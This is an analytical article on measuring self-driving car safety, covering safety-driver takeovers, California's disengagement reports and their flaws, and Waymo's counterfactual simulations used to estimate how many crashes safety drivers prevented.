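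An expert then reviewed the recordings and sorted the 30 takeovers by what would probably have happened without them. The categories were critical failures, where a crash was highly probable; temporary errors that the system would likely have corrected; traffic violations; stuck cars; and safe, legal driving. Six takeovers fell into the last category. In five of them the car was approaching an object it had detected, and in the sixth it was approaching the stop line at a traffic signal. Remote operators made five of the 30 takeovers, all to free a stuck car, so six of the safety driver's 25 takeovers were needless.

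Seegert and colleagues blame a lack of trust and suggest showing the driver how confident the system is. That might help, but the distrust was reasonable. In eight other takeovers, the software had lost track of an object that was still there. In one, it lost track of a bus directly ahead and the car began to accelerate toward it. The driver was therefore right to distrust the software in eight of the 13 takeovers that involved detected objects. With those odds, it makes sense for a driver to take over early, even if some interventions turn out to be unnecessary.

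Six of the 30 takeovers were needless, and at least 11 more don't matter for forecasting crashes. Six of those 11 happened because vehicles were parked in the lane and the van failed to go around them. Four followed a misread traffic light, and one followed a hardware fault that left the van stuck at a signal. The reviewer judged that these 11 involved a blocked car or a traffic violation without immediate danger. No crash was imminent, then, in 17 of the 30 takeovers, and the passing errors would add to that number. An analyst who treated every takeover as a prevented crash would estimate the system's own crash rate to be at least twice what it is.

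These figures come from a research prototype on one short route. A single reviewer categorized the takeovers from recorded data, without asking the safety driver what had prompted each one, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. A commercial system would need far fewer necessary takeovers, but its drivers might also trust it more, so the share of takeovers that are unnecessary could be higher or lower.

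Some evidence from commercial fleets suggests that safety drivers take over more when they trust the system less. In the early California data, Dixit and colleagues found that drivers took over more often in months when the system had disengaged itself more often, with a correlation of 0.73. They interpreted this as drivers losing trust in the system after it disengaged. But the data pooled Google and Mercedes-Benz, whose disengagement rates per mile differed by a factor of nearly 900. A worse system will generally disengage itself more often and also need the driver to take over more often, and that alone could produce the correlation.

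### Crashes that follow a takeover

Harmful takeovers are rarer and harder to identify. The NTSB's account of Uber's fleet includes one possible case, in which an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane and the safety driver took control, steered away and hit a parked car. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with the system driving between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalized it. The test car hit something in only the other two, including the swerve into the parked car.

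The driver's maneuver clearly caused that collision but may also have prevented a head-on crash. The account doesn't show whether the system would have avoided the oncoming vehicle by itself.

Song and colleagues looked for such patterns in California's reports by arranging 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019, in which the system had been driving beforehand, as sequences of events. Forty of the sequences, about a quarter, included a disengagement, and the collision was the next event after a disengagement 68 percent of the time. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out every takeover that worked and can't show how dangerous taking over is. An earlier study that Song and colleagues cite found that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. An immediate collision could also mean that the driver acted too late, or that another car was going to hit the test car whatever anyone did.

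The most recent figures come from *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The paper sorts 1,437 crashes of light vehicles by type. In one type, the car hit an object, parked vehicle, pedestrian or animal ahead of it, with no other driver involved. This type included 21 crashes with a safety driver aboard and the system driving, and 10 in which the safety driver had intentionally switched the system off.

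Four of those 10 crashes involved parked vehicles, compared with three of the 21 in which the system was still driving. This would be consistent with safety drivers sometimes swerving away from one danger and into a parked car, as Uber's driver did, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. NHTSA doesn't give causes, so some of the 10 drivers may have switched the system off for unrelated reasons and then driven badly.

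### What companies tell their drivers

When a safety driver takes over depends partly on the company's instructions, which have differed widely between companies. Google told its drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, including for ride comfort or because of erratic behavior by other road users, according to Dixit and colleagues. It later sorted the takeovers and reported only those needed for safety. It reported 69 for the period to November 2015, and its simulations indicated that 13 of them had prevented a collision.

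Uber, by contrast, expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system made an error or misclassified an object, according to the NTSB's description of the emergency design. In practice, drivers probably took over at other times too, since the tablet in Uber's cars had a button for labeling takeovers in non-hazardous situations.

Taken literally, Uber's policy left drivers very little time to prevent a crash. In Tempe, the system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A driver who waited until then and took 0.83 seconds to respond would have had less than 0.4 seconds to brake, but a full stop from that speed took about 2.1 seconds. A person watching the road would have seen the danger sooner, but how much sooner they would have acted depends on how certain the company wants its drivers to be before they take over.

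Telling safety drivers to take over early should increase both their catch rate and the number of needless takeovers. If two companies ran identical software, the one whose drivers waited longer would therefore report fewer takeovers but have more crashes. Neither Google nor Uber published a trial of the same software under both instructions, so the size of the effect in their fleets is unknown.

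The Autoware rides give a rough idea of the effect on takeovers. If that van's safety driver had followed Uber's policy, the six needless takeovers would disappear, and so would three in which the van had misread a red signal but was in no immediate danger. Someone would still have to move the van when it got stuck. That leaves 21 takeovers instead of 30, or one every 11 km instead of one every 8 km. The van would seem to have improved by 40 percent, although its software was the same and it had run three red lights. Some of the remaining rescues might also have come too late to prevent a crash.

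Companies seldom change one thing at a time, so such effects are hard to isolate afterwards. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car. It had removed that person about five months before the crash to get more cars on the road. It also added the chime for inattentive drivers, kept Volvo's own emergency braking on during automated driving, and rewrote the software to track an object's earlier positions, account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and brake immediately in an emergency. By the time of the NTSB report, it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. If its crash rate fell after that, any of these changes could have been responsible, and the second employee and the chime would not help a car with nobody in it.

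## Why disengagement counts mislead

In 2014, California began requiring companies to report disengagements, the times their test cars dropped out of automated mode, and the state's DMV published the results every year. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the last complete reporting year before the state replaced the requirement, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Anyone could divide each company's disengagements by its miles, sort the results and conclude that the company with the lowest rate had the safest system, which is the same ranking claim made with crashes.

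### What the reports contained

Under an earlier version of California DMV's *Article 3.7*, a switch out of automated mode in a car with a safety driver counted as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. That definition was still current in January 2025, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*.

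California's rule did not require companies to report a disengagement when a driver switched the system off at the end of a shift, or when a car failed in Arizona. The rule also covered only testing, so when a company moved cars into commercial service under a deployment permit, their disengagements no longer appeared in the reports. The California Legislature's *AB3061*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, proposed requiring companies to report disengagements during both testing and deployment.

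The rule left companies to decide when safety had "required" a takeover. Suppose a safety driver brakes because the test car is approaching a stopped bus a little faster than the driver likes. One company might report this as a safety takeover, while another might attribute it to passenger comfort and not report it.

Even the California DMV has described its old reporting rule in different ways. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The old text did not go that far, but some companies seem to have read it that way. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that safety drivers initiated an average of 86 percent of disengagements in the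 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them out of caution. Most entries therefore recorded a decision by a safety driver, who will not be in a driverless car.

Differences in how companies report disengagements can obscure everything else in the data. Khan and colleagues summarize an earlier study of the reports from September 2014 to November 2018, which contained 159,840 disengagements. Two companies reported about 147,000 of these, or 92 percent. Both described every driver takeover with the same phrase, "operator takeover", so the researchers dropped their reports. They also dropped entries that companies had recorded as planned tests of new features, which hardly fit the state's definition. After these and other exclusions, 5,731 disengagements remained.

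### Ranking companies by their 2019 figures

In the 2019 reports, Waymo had about one disengagement every 13,200 miles, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had one every 12,200 miles. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which was then developing its own system, had one every 26 miles.

Chance could easily produce the 8 percent gap between Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement rates, even if both companies had driven the same roads and counted in the same way. To rule chance out at the usual 95 percent level, each company would need about 1,300 disengagements, which would take around 17 million miles at those rates. All the companies testing in California together drove only a little over half that distance in the 2024–2025 reporting year.

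Lyft's disengagement rate was about 500 times Waymo's, far too large a gap to be chance. Lyft's system was probably less mature, but we can't tell from the rates by how much. As a hypothetical example, if Lyft's drivers were ten times as likely to take over in a given situation, and its roads produced five times as many difficult situations per mile, those differences would account for a factor of 50, leaving a factor of 10 for the system itself. The reports don't include the data needed to replace these invented numbers with real ones.

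Disengagement counts also depend on the purpose of the test. A company that sends its cars out to look for situations they handle badly will have more disengagements than one practicing a route it plans to open to passengers. The first company will look worse, even though its testing may be more useful.

### How easier roads halve the rate

A company can also lower its disengagement rate without changing its system, by testing more on easier roads. Suppose a system has one disengagement per 1,000 miles on busy city streets and 0.2 per 1,000 miles on quiet suburban ones. If the company drives three quarters of its test miles in the city and the rest in the suburbs one year, then reverses those shares the next, its overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 per 1,000 miles.

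| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Suburban miles | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Disengagements in the city | 75 | 25 |
| Disengagements in the suburbs | 5 | 15 |
| All disengagements | 80 | 40 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The rate halves even though the system performs the same as before on every street. If the software had become 20 percent worse on both kinds of road, the company would have had 48 disengagements in the second year and could still have announced a 40 percent improvement.

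Separate rates for each kind of road would solve much of this problem, but the old reports didn't contain enough information to calculate them. Companies had to give the type of road for each disengagement, such as a freeway, a rural road or a street, but for mileage they had to give only each car's monthly total. A reader could see that 75 disengagements had happened on streets, but not how many miles the cars had driven there. Even mileage by road type wouldn't have separated the busy and quiet roads in this example, because both would count as streets.

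If investors, journalists or officials treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, companies have an incentive to improve the rate rather than safety itself, as Zhao and colleagues warn. A company could test on easier roads, move its difficult testing out of state or classify more takeovers as matters of comfort. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is the worst of these options because it puts other road users at risk.

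### What Waymo and Cruise objected to

Two of the companies with low disengagement rates criticized the measure. In a January 2020 essay called *The Disengagement Myth*, Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt argued that disengagements don't show whether a car is ready for commercial service. He said the public should instead get a fair statistical comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers in the same environment. Waymo said the following month that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities and did not distinguish its performance from that of other companies.

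The two companies' main criticism of the reports is correct, whatever their motives were. Both were developing commercial robotaxi services and stood to gain if people stopped paying attention to the reports, because each disengagement was a public admission that something had gone wrong or that an employee thought it was about to. But both reported low rates for 2019, so neither was making excuses for a bad result.

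Vogt's alternative, a comparison with human drivers, is the right test of a driverless car, but it requires driverless miles. It would also depend on data that the company holds and chooses how to present, whereas the law required every company with a testing permit to report disengagements.

The best argument for keeping disengagement reports is that engineers can learn from them. Crashes are rare and reveal little about why a system struggles, while disengagements are common and many of them are near misses. Zhao and colleagues, who otherwise criticize the measure severely, accept that near misses help engineers judge how far a crash-free system still is from its safety target and fix faults before they hurt anyone.

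Khan and colleagues used the reports to sort the 2022 and 2023 disengagements by the part of the driving task that had gone wrong. Among those with a known cause, about 24 percent involved prediction, such as misjudging where another road user would move. Planning the car's own path accounted for 21 percent, perception and general system problems, such as hardware faults, for 17 percent each, control of the car for 11 percent, and the car's estimate of its own position for 9 percent. Only 1 percent had causes outside the system.

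However, these figures come from reports that mostly repeated the same wording. Only 4 percent contained a distinct description of what had happened. The DMV had given companies no standard list of causes, and the amount of detail varied widely between them. Khan and colleagues therefore say that their categories generally describe what the system did poorly, not the root cause. They recommend consistent categories and more detail about the road, weather and traffic, which would have been a reason to keep the reports and improve them.

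Disengagement counts can also be useful within one company if its roads, instructions to drivers and reporting practice stay the same. If a fleet drives the same streets every month and its disengagements caused by prediction errors fall from 30 to 10, the engineers have probably fixed something. Usually only the company can check whether those conditions hold.

### What California requires now

The California DMV opened new draft rules to public comment in April 2025 and revised them twice. The industry opposed expanding disengagement reports, arguing that other measures were more directly connected to safety. The DMV agreed and wrote that it was removing the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* adds that the change would avoid excessive reporting of routine deactivations.

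California's new autonomous vehicle rules were approved on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilizations and hard braking among the measures that companies must report. Reporting begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be August 26, 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval.

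Companies with a supervised testing permit must send the California DMV a monthly report of system failures instead of disengagements. The report covers every case in which a safety driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. For each failure, companies must give the time, the coordinates, a cause from a set of categories and a plain-language description. They must include the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened, so a company can't use its own simulator to lower the count.

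A lot now depends on what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a system correctly detects a pedestrian at the curb but predicts that she will wait. She steps into the road, and the safety driver brakes. The old rule clearly covered this takeover if safety required it. Under the new rule, a company might argue that the system predicted poorly but did not malfunction. The list of causes includes the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV wants companies to report at least some of these cases. Prediction was the most common cause of disengagements in the federal study, so a company's total could change considerably depending on how it interprets "malfunction." If companies interpret the word narrowly, their reports will largely leave out mistakes that only the safety driver noticed, which are the ones that matter most once that driver is gone.

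The new reports give the coordinates of each failure to within about ten meters, but companies still report each car's total miles without dividing them by type of road. They must, however, separate miles driven under the supervised permit from those driven under the driverless one.

Hard braking is a more objective measure because the car's own data show whether an event counts. Companies must report whenever the system brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration due to gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second, or 7 mph. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The safety driver still affects this record, because a driver who brakes first ends automated driving before the system can brake hard.

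### Why a good forecast is not a safety forecast

Disengagements are much more common than serious crashes, so researchers have tried to project the disengagement trend forward. Zhao and colleagues did this in an earlier paper, using software reliability growth models. These fit a curve to the record so far, on the assumption that failures gradually become less frequent as engineers test the software and fix the faults they find. They fitted several of these models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and compared the forecasts with what happened next. They then improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors.

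The method predicted disengagements well, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for planning road tests. But they argue that no one should use it to decide whether a car is safe, even when its forecasts have proved accurate.

They divide disengagements into passive ones, in which the system detects a problem and hands over control, and active ones, in which the system detects nothing and the driver steps in. Both kinds depend on a human reacting well. The count therefore includes needless takeovers, which they call false positives, and omits false negatives, which are dangers that neither the car nor the driver recognized and that by luck caused no harm.

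These errors change over time, so they don't cancel out of a trend. Suppose a system gets into 100 dangerous situations in a year. Its safety drivers take over in 90 of them and also make 60 needless takeovers, for a total of 150. The next year, engineers make the ride smoother but don't fix any of the dangerous behavior. The drivers trust the car more, so they make only 20 needless takeovers, but they also catch only 80 of that year's 100 dangerous situations. The total falls to 100. A forecaster would see a one-third improvement, even though the system is as dangerous as before and its supervision has got worse.

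Zhao and colleagues also object that a downward trend over many software updates doesn't mean each update is an improvement, a problem that would remain even if the count were perfectly clean. The decision to remove the driver concerns only the latest version. If that version is much worse than the one before, a model that extends the old trend won't reflect the change until failures start to occur sooner than predicted.

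A hypothetical fleet has 50 disengagements in 500,000 miles, one of which would have been a serious crash without the safety driver. An update then fixes a mapping error that had caused ten of the harmless disengagements, but introduces a fault that would cause one more serious crash over the same distance. The fleet now has 41 disengagements, 18 percent fewer, but the rate of serious crashes it would have without a safety driver has doubled from two to four per million miles. In 50,000 miles, California's minimum for a driverless testing permit, the fleet would have only about a 10 percent chance of encountering the new fault.

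To rely on the trend, a company would need good evidence that every update makes dangerous failures less likely. Zhao and colleagues describe an argument showing this as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible", especially for systems built on machine learning, where retraining can change behavior in unexpected places. They suggest that limits on how developers retrain the software, or thorough simulator tests before each release, might help support such an argument.

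They also see a more modest use for these forecasts, as the starting belief in a statistical assessment that then adds other evidence. This would first require removing needless takeovers from the log and adding the dangers that nobody noticed. The model would also need a record of accuracy at very high confidence levels, such as 99 percent, where researchers have rarely tested these models.

### Do disengagements go with crashes?

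Several studies come close to testing whether companies or periods with more disengagements also have more crashes, but their results don't settle the question.

The 2014 to 2018 data that Khan and colleagues summarize include 124 crashes in about 3.67 million miles, or one crash for every 1,289 disengagements. Without the 147,000 disengagements from the two companies with identical descriptions, the ratio is roughly one for every 104, although the crash count still includes any crashes those companies had. The ratio is no use for converting disengagements into crashes, because the reporting habits of two companies change it twelvefold.

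Trends over time give a reason to doubt that disengagements track crashes. Zhao and colleagues discuss two statistical studies. In one, Banerjee and colleagues found that disengagements per mile fell as cumulative mileage grew over three years of road tests. The other found that the crash rate stayed roughly constant over time. This fits Dixit and colleagues' early analysis, which found that the number of crashes rose closely in line with the miles driven. If disengagements tracked crashes, the crash rate should have fallen too.

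The systems may have improved despite this. In many test-fleet crashes, another vehicle runs into the test car, and better software prevents only some of these. Safety drivers might also have become less attentive while the systems improved, which would keep the supervised crash rate about the same. The studies also covered different data, and with so few crashes, a moderate fall in the rate would be hard to detect.

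Comparing companies is also hard, because a company that drives ten times as far will tend to have about ten times as many disengagements and crashes. The totals will rise together even if the rates are unrelated. An analyst has to compare rates instead, but for most companies the crash rate is little more than noise. At the 2014 to 2018 average of one crash every 29,600 miles, a company that drove 50,000 miles would have 1.7 crashes on average and an 18 percent chance of reporting none.

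Even a clear correlation between disengagements and crashes would be hard to interpret. Worse software should increase both, but a more cautious safety driver increases disengagements and reduces crashes. A researcher could therefore find a positive correlation, a negative one or none, depending on which effect is stronger among the companies studied.

The federal study of the 2022 and 2023 reports doesn't test the link between disengagements and crashes either. Khan and colleagues classified the causes of disengagements to make a first list of things that might also cause crashes, and left the study of crashes to later papers. They found that prediction errors are the most common cause of disengagements, but these errors may not be the most common cause of crashes. Safety drivers may be especially good at catching them, or especially quick to take over when they suspect one.

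A direct test would compare each system's disengagement rate with a safety driver to its later crash rate without one, on the same roads and with nearly the same software. None of these studies did that. Researchers who tried it in California today would have only a handful of companies to compare.

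## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

The test record doesn't show which takeovers prevented a crash and which were needless, so Schwall and colleagues used counterfactual simulation to tell them apart. They covered a year of Waymo's supervised driving around Phoenix and described every actual and simulated contact event, so outsiders can calculate a real fleet's catch rate.

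### Waymo's method, step by step

Waymo's engineers start the simulation at the moment of disengagement. They give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment, along with the sensor recordings, and let it drive on for a few seconds. For the 2020 paper, they used the software version that had been in the car. Because everything up to the takeover really happened, much less has to be made up than in a wholly artificial scene.

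The engineers then check whether the simulated car ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user. An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because the other road users were responding to what the safety driver did, not to what the system would have done.

Schwall and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. A Waymo car with another vehicle behind it detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and starts to slow. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

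When there is an overlap, the engineers replace the recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions. The modeled driver expects traffic to behave in a certain way, notices when it doesn't, and brakes or swerves after a delay, within the limits of human ability. Waymo has separate models for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy trucks, and for different triggers, such as a braking vehicle ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstruction. It calibrated them with data from real crashes and near-crashes. In the crosswalk example, the model determines when the following driver brakes, and the engineers then check again whether the two vehicles touch.

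If the simulation shows a contact, the engineers grade its severity by what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle. They use the severity classes of ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. S0 means they expect no injury, S1 means at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse, and the scale runs up to S3, for possible critical injuries.

### What the simulations added

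Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts in the 6.1 million supervised miles and 65,000 driverless miles that the paper covers. The simulations added 27 contacts that safety drivers had prevented. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the driver took over too late to avoid contact, but the simulated outcome without the takeover was moderately worse. Schwall and colleagues use the simulated severity for those two, so their abstract gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, for the same total of 47.

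Thirty of the 47 contacts were minor (S0), including three in which a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary Waymo car. The other 17 were S1. In eight of these, an airbag went off, or would have gone off, in at least one vehicle. Five of the eight happened only in simulation, so reports of real collisions alone would omit most of the worst outcomes. They would also omit the most severe one, in which an oncoming driver turned left across the Waymo car's path. The simulated Waymo car braked fully but slowed by only 12 mph before the impact.

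Schwall and colleagues stress that nearly all 47 events, including all eight of the most severe, involved someone else driving badly or breaking a traffic rule. That matters for assigning fault, but safety drivers still avoided 27 of the contacts, so another person's error didn't always make a contact unavoidable. Four of the simulated collisions began when another vehicle tried to pass a Waymo car on the right while it was slowing for a right turn with its signal on. The safety driver took over each time. In the simulations, the system made the turn and the vehicles collided.

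An ordinary driver might not have done as well as Waymo's trained safety drivers, but the 27 contacts those drivers prevented show the protection the system loses without them.

### The implied catch rate

One of the 20 actual contacts happened in driverless operation, which leaves 19 under supervision. Adding the 27 prevented ones gives 46 contacts that the system would have had alone, so:

catch rate = 27 / (19 + 27) = 59 percent

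Safety drivers reduced the contact rate from an estimated 7.5 per million miles (46 / 6.1) to 3.1 (19 / 6.1). If this estimate is right, the system's own contact rate was 2.4 times the rate in the raw supervised record.

That figure depends on the assumptions that all 27 simulated contacts would really have happened, that the simulations missed none, and that the safety drivers caused none of the 19 actual contacts. Using 7.5 as a forecast for driverless cars also requires assuming that removing the driver changes nothing else. Even if all this holds, 46 events is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 44 to 72 percent.

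These rates include contacts too slight to cause damage, so they aren't comparable to the human rate of about 2 police-reported crashes per million miles. Schwall and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers don't report 60 percent of property-damage crashes to the police, and that estimate excludes contacts without damage.

The average also hides a large difference between types of collision. The table below covers the 46 supervised contacts and counts the two late takeovers as simulated, as Schwall and colleagues do.

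| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 13 | 2 | 13% |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| All others | 2 | 4 | 67% |

In all 13 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, usually while it was stopped or moving slowly. A safety driver can do little to prevent this. But at intersections, a driver who sees danger ahead can brake or hold back, and Waymo's drivers nearly always did so in time.

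The supervised record was therefore misleading about both the number and the kind of crashes to expect. Rear-end contacts made up at least 13 of the 19 actual contacts, but only 15 of the 46 that the system would have had without a safety driver. Angled contacts, which injure people more often, would have been as common as rear-end ones. The 59 percent figure also depends on how often each type of conflict arose around Phoenix in 2019. A company that applied it to a city with more difficult intersections could get a very inaccurate estimate, even with the same drivers and software.

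The simulations allow a more direct estimate of serious crashes. None of the actual or simulated contacts was above S1. By the rule of three, having none in 6.1 million miles puts the upper bound on their rate at about 0.5 per million miles. Because the count includes simulated outcomes, this bound applies to the system without a safety driver's takeovers. It still allows one such crash every 2 million miles, and Schwall and colleagues say that their mileage is too small for meaningful conclusions about how often S2 or S3 crashes would occur.

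### One modeled reaction per person

In Waymo's 2020 models, each road user had a single response to a given situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this to keep the models transparent and simple, but acknowledge that real people differ in how fast they react and where they are looking.

A hypothetical version of the crosswalk case shows how much this can matter. Suppose both vehicles are traveling at 30 mph, or 44 feet per second, with 60 feet between them, and the front one brakes to a stop. If the driver behind brakes equally hard, each second of delay reduces the final gap by 44 feet, so the vehicles collide if the delay exceeds 1.36 seconds. A model with a fixed delay of 1.13 seconds, an average for ordinary drivers, always predicts a stop with 10 feet to spare. If one real driver in ten takes longer than 1.36 seconds, a hundred such takeovers would have prevented about ten collisions.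 The simulation would show no collisions with the 1.13-second delay and a hundred with a fixed delay of 1.5 seconds.

Other simulations are just as sensitive to their assumptions. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulates a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in traffic. With moderate braking, raising the assumed reaction time from 2 to 2.5 seconds increased the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision from 19 to 37 percent.

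The spread of behavior matters as well as the average. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) simulated traffic under two assumptions about how widely behavior varies. A bell curve, in which extreme behavior is very rare, consistently produced too few crashes, while a distribution called a shifted power law produced crash rates that matched real ones. Waymo's single response has no spread, so if it represents a typical person, the simulations will probably miss collisions that happen only when somebody reacts unusually late.

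Simulated drivers can also be too good at avoiding collisions. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), researchers scripted a leading car to brake in front of a simulated follower. With the default settings of a standard car-following model, the follower never hit the leading car because it always kept a very large gap. The researchers had to add more aggressive drivers to make the test useful. This problem affects Waymo's method less, because the gap at the moment of takeover comes from a recording. Simulated drivers can also be too bad at avoiding collisions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated crashes with real ones, in which drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. In two existing programs for generating crash scenarios, vehicles mostly accelerated into the conflict instead.

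Waymo owns its behavior models, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis with different reactions. They could build their own models from the driving data Waymo has released to researchers, but *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) found that this dataset underrepresents short following distances and sharp decelerations compared with independent recordings. The two sets of recordings differ in place, time and equipment, which may explain some of the gap. Still, simulated drivers based on the Waymo dataset might well leave more room and brake more gently than real drivers do.

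### Collisions the simulations could miss

Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. They don't give the total number of disengagements, but if 27 prevented contacts are less than 0.1 percent of it, it must be more than 27,000, or at least one every 226 miles on average.

With so many disengagements, even a tiny error rate in the simulations would change the results. If they wrongly showed no contact in one of every thousand disengagements, they would have missed at least 27 contacts. The catch rate would then be about 74 percent instead of 59, and the system's own contact rate about 12 per million miles instead of 7.5. An error rate that high across all disengagements is unlikely, because many were routine, with nothing nearby to hit. But Waymo described only the events that ended in contact, so readers can't check the thousands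 of others.

The order of the steps also biases the simulation toward finding too few contacts. The engineers model other people's reactions only when the first check finds an overlap, so modeling them can remove a suspected collision but never add one. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a cyclist who is about to pull out, and the cyclist sees the gap and crosses well ahead of the car's original path. Without the takeover, the cyclist might have hesitated and then crossed directly in front of the car. If the cyclist's recorded path does not overlap with the simulated car, the engineers would record no contact and never model the hesitation.

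Waymo simulated only a few seconds after each disengagement and did not model secondary collisions, such as a car bouncing off one vehicle into another. Schwall and colleagues argue that leaving out secondary collisions matters little. In police-reported crashes on similar roads, 99 percent of collisions between vehicles had no later impact worse than the first, and the figure for fatal crashes was 95 percent. The short simulation time is harder to dismiss, because it would miss a crash in which the car stopped in a traffic lane for no good reason and another driver hit it half a minute later.

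The method also can't reveal dangers that nobody noticed, since it starts from takeovers. If a system drives too close to a cyclist and the safety driver doesn't react, there is no takeover to simulate. This doesn't bias the contact count, because the system drove that stretch by itself and missed the cyclist. But the near miss was partly luck, and a fleet that drives many more miles will sometimes hit a cyclist in a similar situation.

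### Why other studies report much higher shares

Waymo's figure of less than 0.1 percent can be consistent with the sample of Song and colleagues, in which 68 percent of disengagements (about 28 of 41) led straight to a collision. Those 41 disengagements all came from crash reports, so the 68 percent describes how quickly a crash followed a failed takeover, not how often takeovers fail or are necessary.

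Two earlier studies that Song and colleagues cite also counted disengagements without a crash. About 0.5 percent of all disengagements led to a crash in one study, and about 0.8 percent in the other. At the lower rate, which is one crash per 178 disengagements, the 41 crashes would correspond to about 7,300 disengagements, and the 28 immediate collisions would be 0.4 percent of them.

In Google's early simulations, 13 of 69 reported takeovers, or about one in five, had prevented a collision. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the same share.

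| Source of the figure | Disengagements included | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 41 found in crash reports | Collision was the next event | 68% |
| Google's early simulations | Manual ones reported to California | Simulated collision | About 20% |
| Studies that Song and colleagues cite | All those reported to California | Actual crash | 0.5–0.8% |
| Schwall and colleagues | Every switch out of automated mode | Simulated contact | Under 0.1% |

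Most of the drop from 20 percent to under 0.1 percent comes from a difference in which disengagements were counted, rather than from Waymo's drivers becoming more cautious. California's definition covered only disengagements related to safety or a failure, whereas the 2020 paper includes every routine one. In California, Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,200 miles for 2019. At that rate, 6.1 million miles in Phoenix would have produced about 460 reportable disengagements, and 27 prevented contacts would be about 6 percent of them. This conversion is rough because the roads were different. The catch rate avoids the problem of differing definitions because it excludes needless and routine disengagements.

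### Checking simulations against real outcomes

Once a safety driver takes over, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing predictions in a simulator, where researchers can run the same scene twice and change only what the car does. This shows whether a model can predict the effect of a different action in the simulator, but not whether the simulator resembles a real street.

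Engineers can also test a simulator on real driving with no takeover, where they know what happened next. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives with simulations of the same drives, made by reconstructing the scenes from recordings. The two agreed closely on how near the car came to another vehicle and how well it kept to the center of its lane, with correlations above 0.9.

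They then used the real drives to correct the simulator instead of trusting it outright. In simplified form:

estimate = real average + (simulated average over many scenes − simulated average over the scenes also driven for real)

Luo and colleagues scale the correction in brackets according to how closely simulated results follow real ones. When they estimated the nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 real drives combined with 781 extra simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. But they measured distances and lane position, not collisions, and they warn that an average may not capture the rare cases that matter for safety. Waymo could not correct its takeover simulations in this way, because a takeover has no matching real drive in which the system kept driving.

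*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether world models, AI systems that generate video of what might happen next, can reproduce real crashes. For each of 100 dashcam videos of crashes, three models received a single frame from about half a second before impact and the path the car had followed. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, showed a collision in only 9 and 12 percent of cases. They often made the car leave the given path, for instance by slowing down, or kept the gap to the other vehicle from closing. The paper's new model, whose training data included crash videos, showed the collision in 86 percent of cases.

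The researchers blame the training data, in which drivers and safety operators had resolved nearly every conflict before it became a crash. A model trained on supervised driving learns mostly from dangerous moments that end well, so successful takeovers can distort a simulator as well as a crash record. Waymo's 2020 method instead combined recorded paths with behavior models calibrated on crashes. The poor results for Vista and GEM show why a company should test its simulator on real crashes before using it to estimate a catch rate, but they don't show that Waymo's simulations were wrong.

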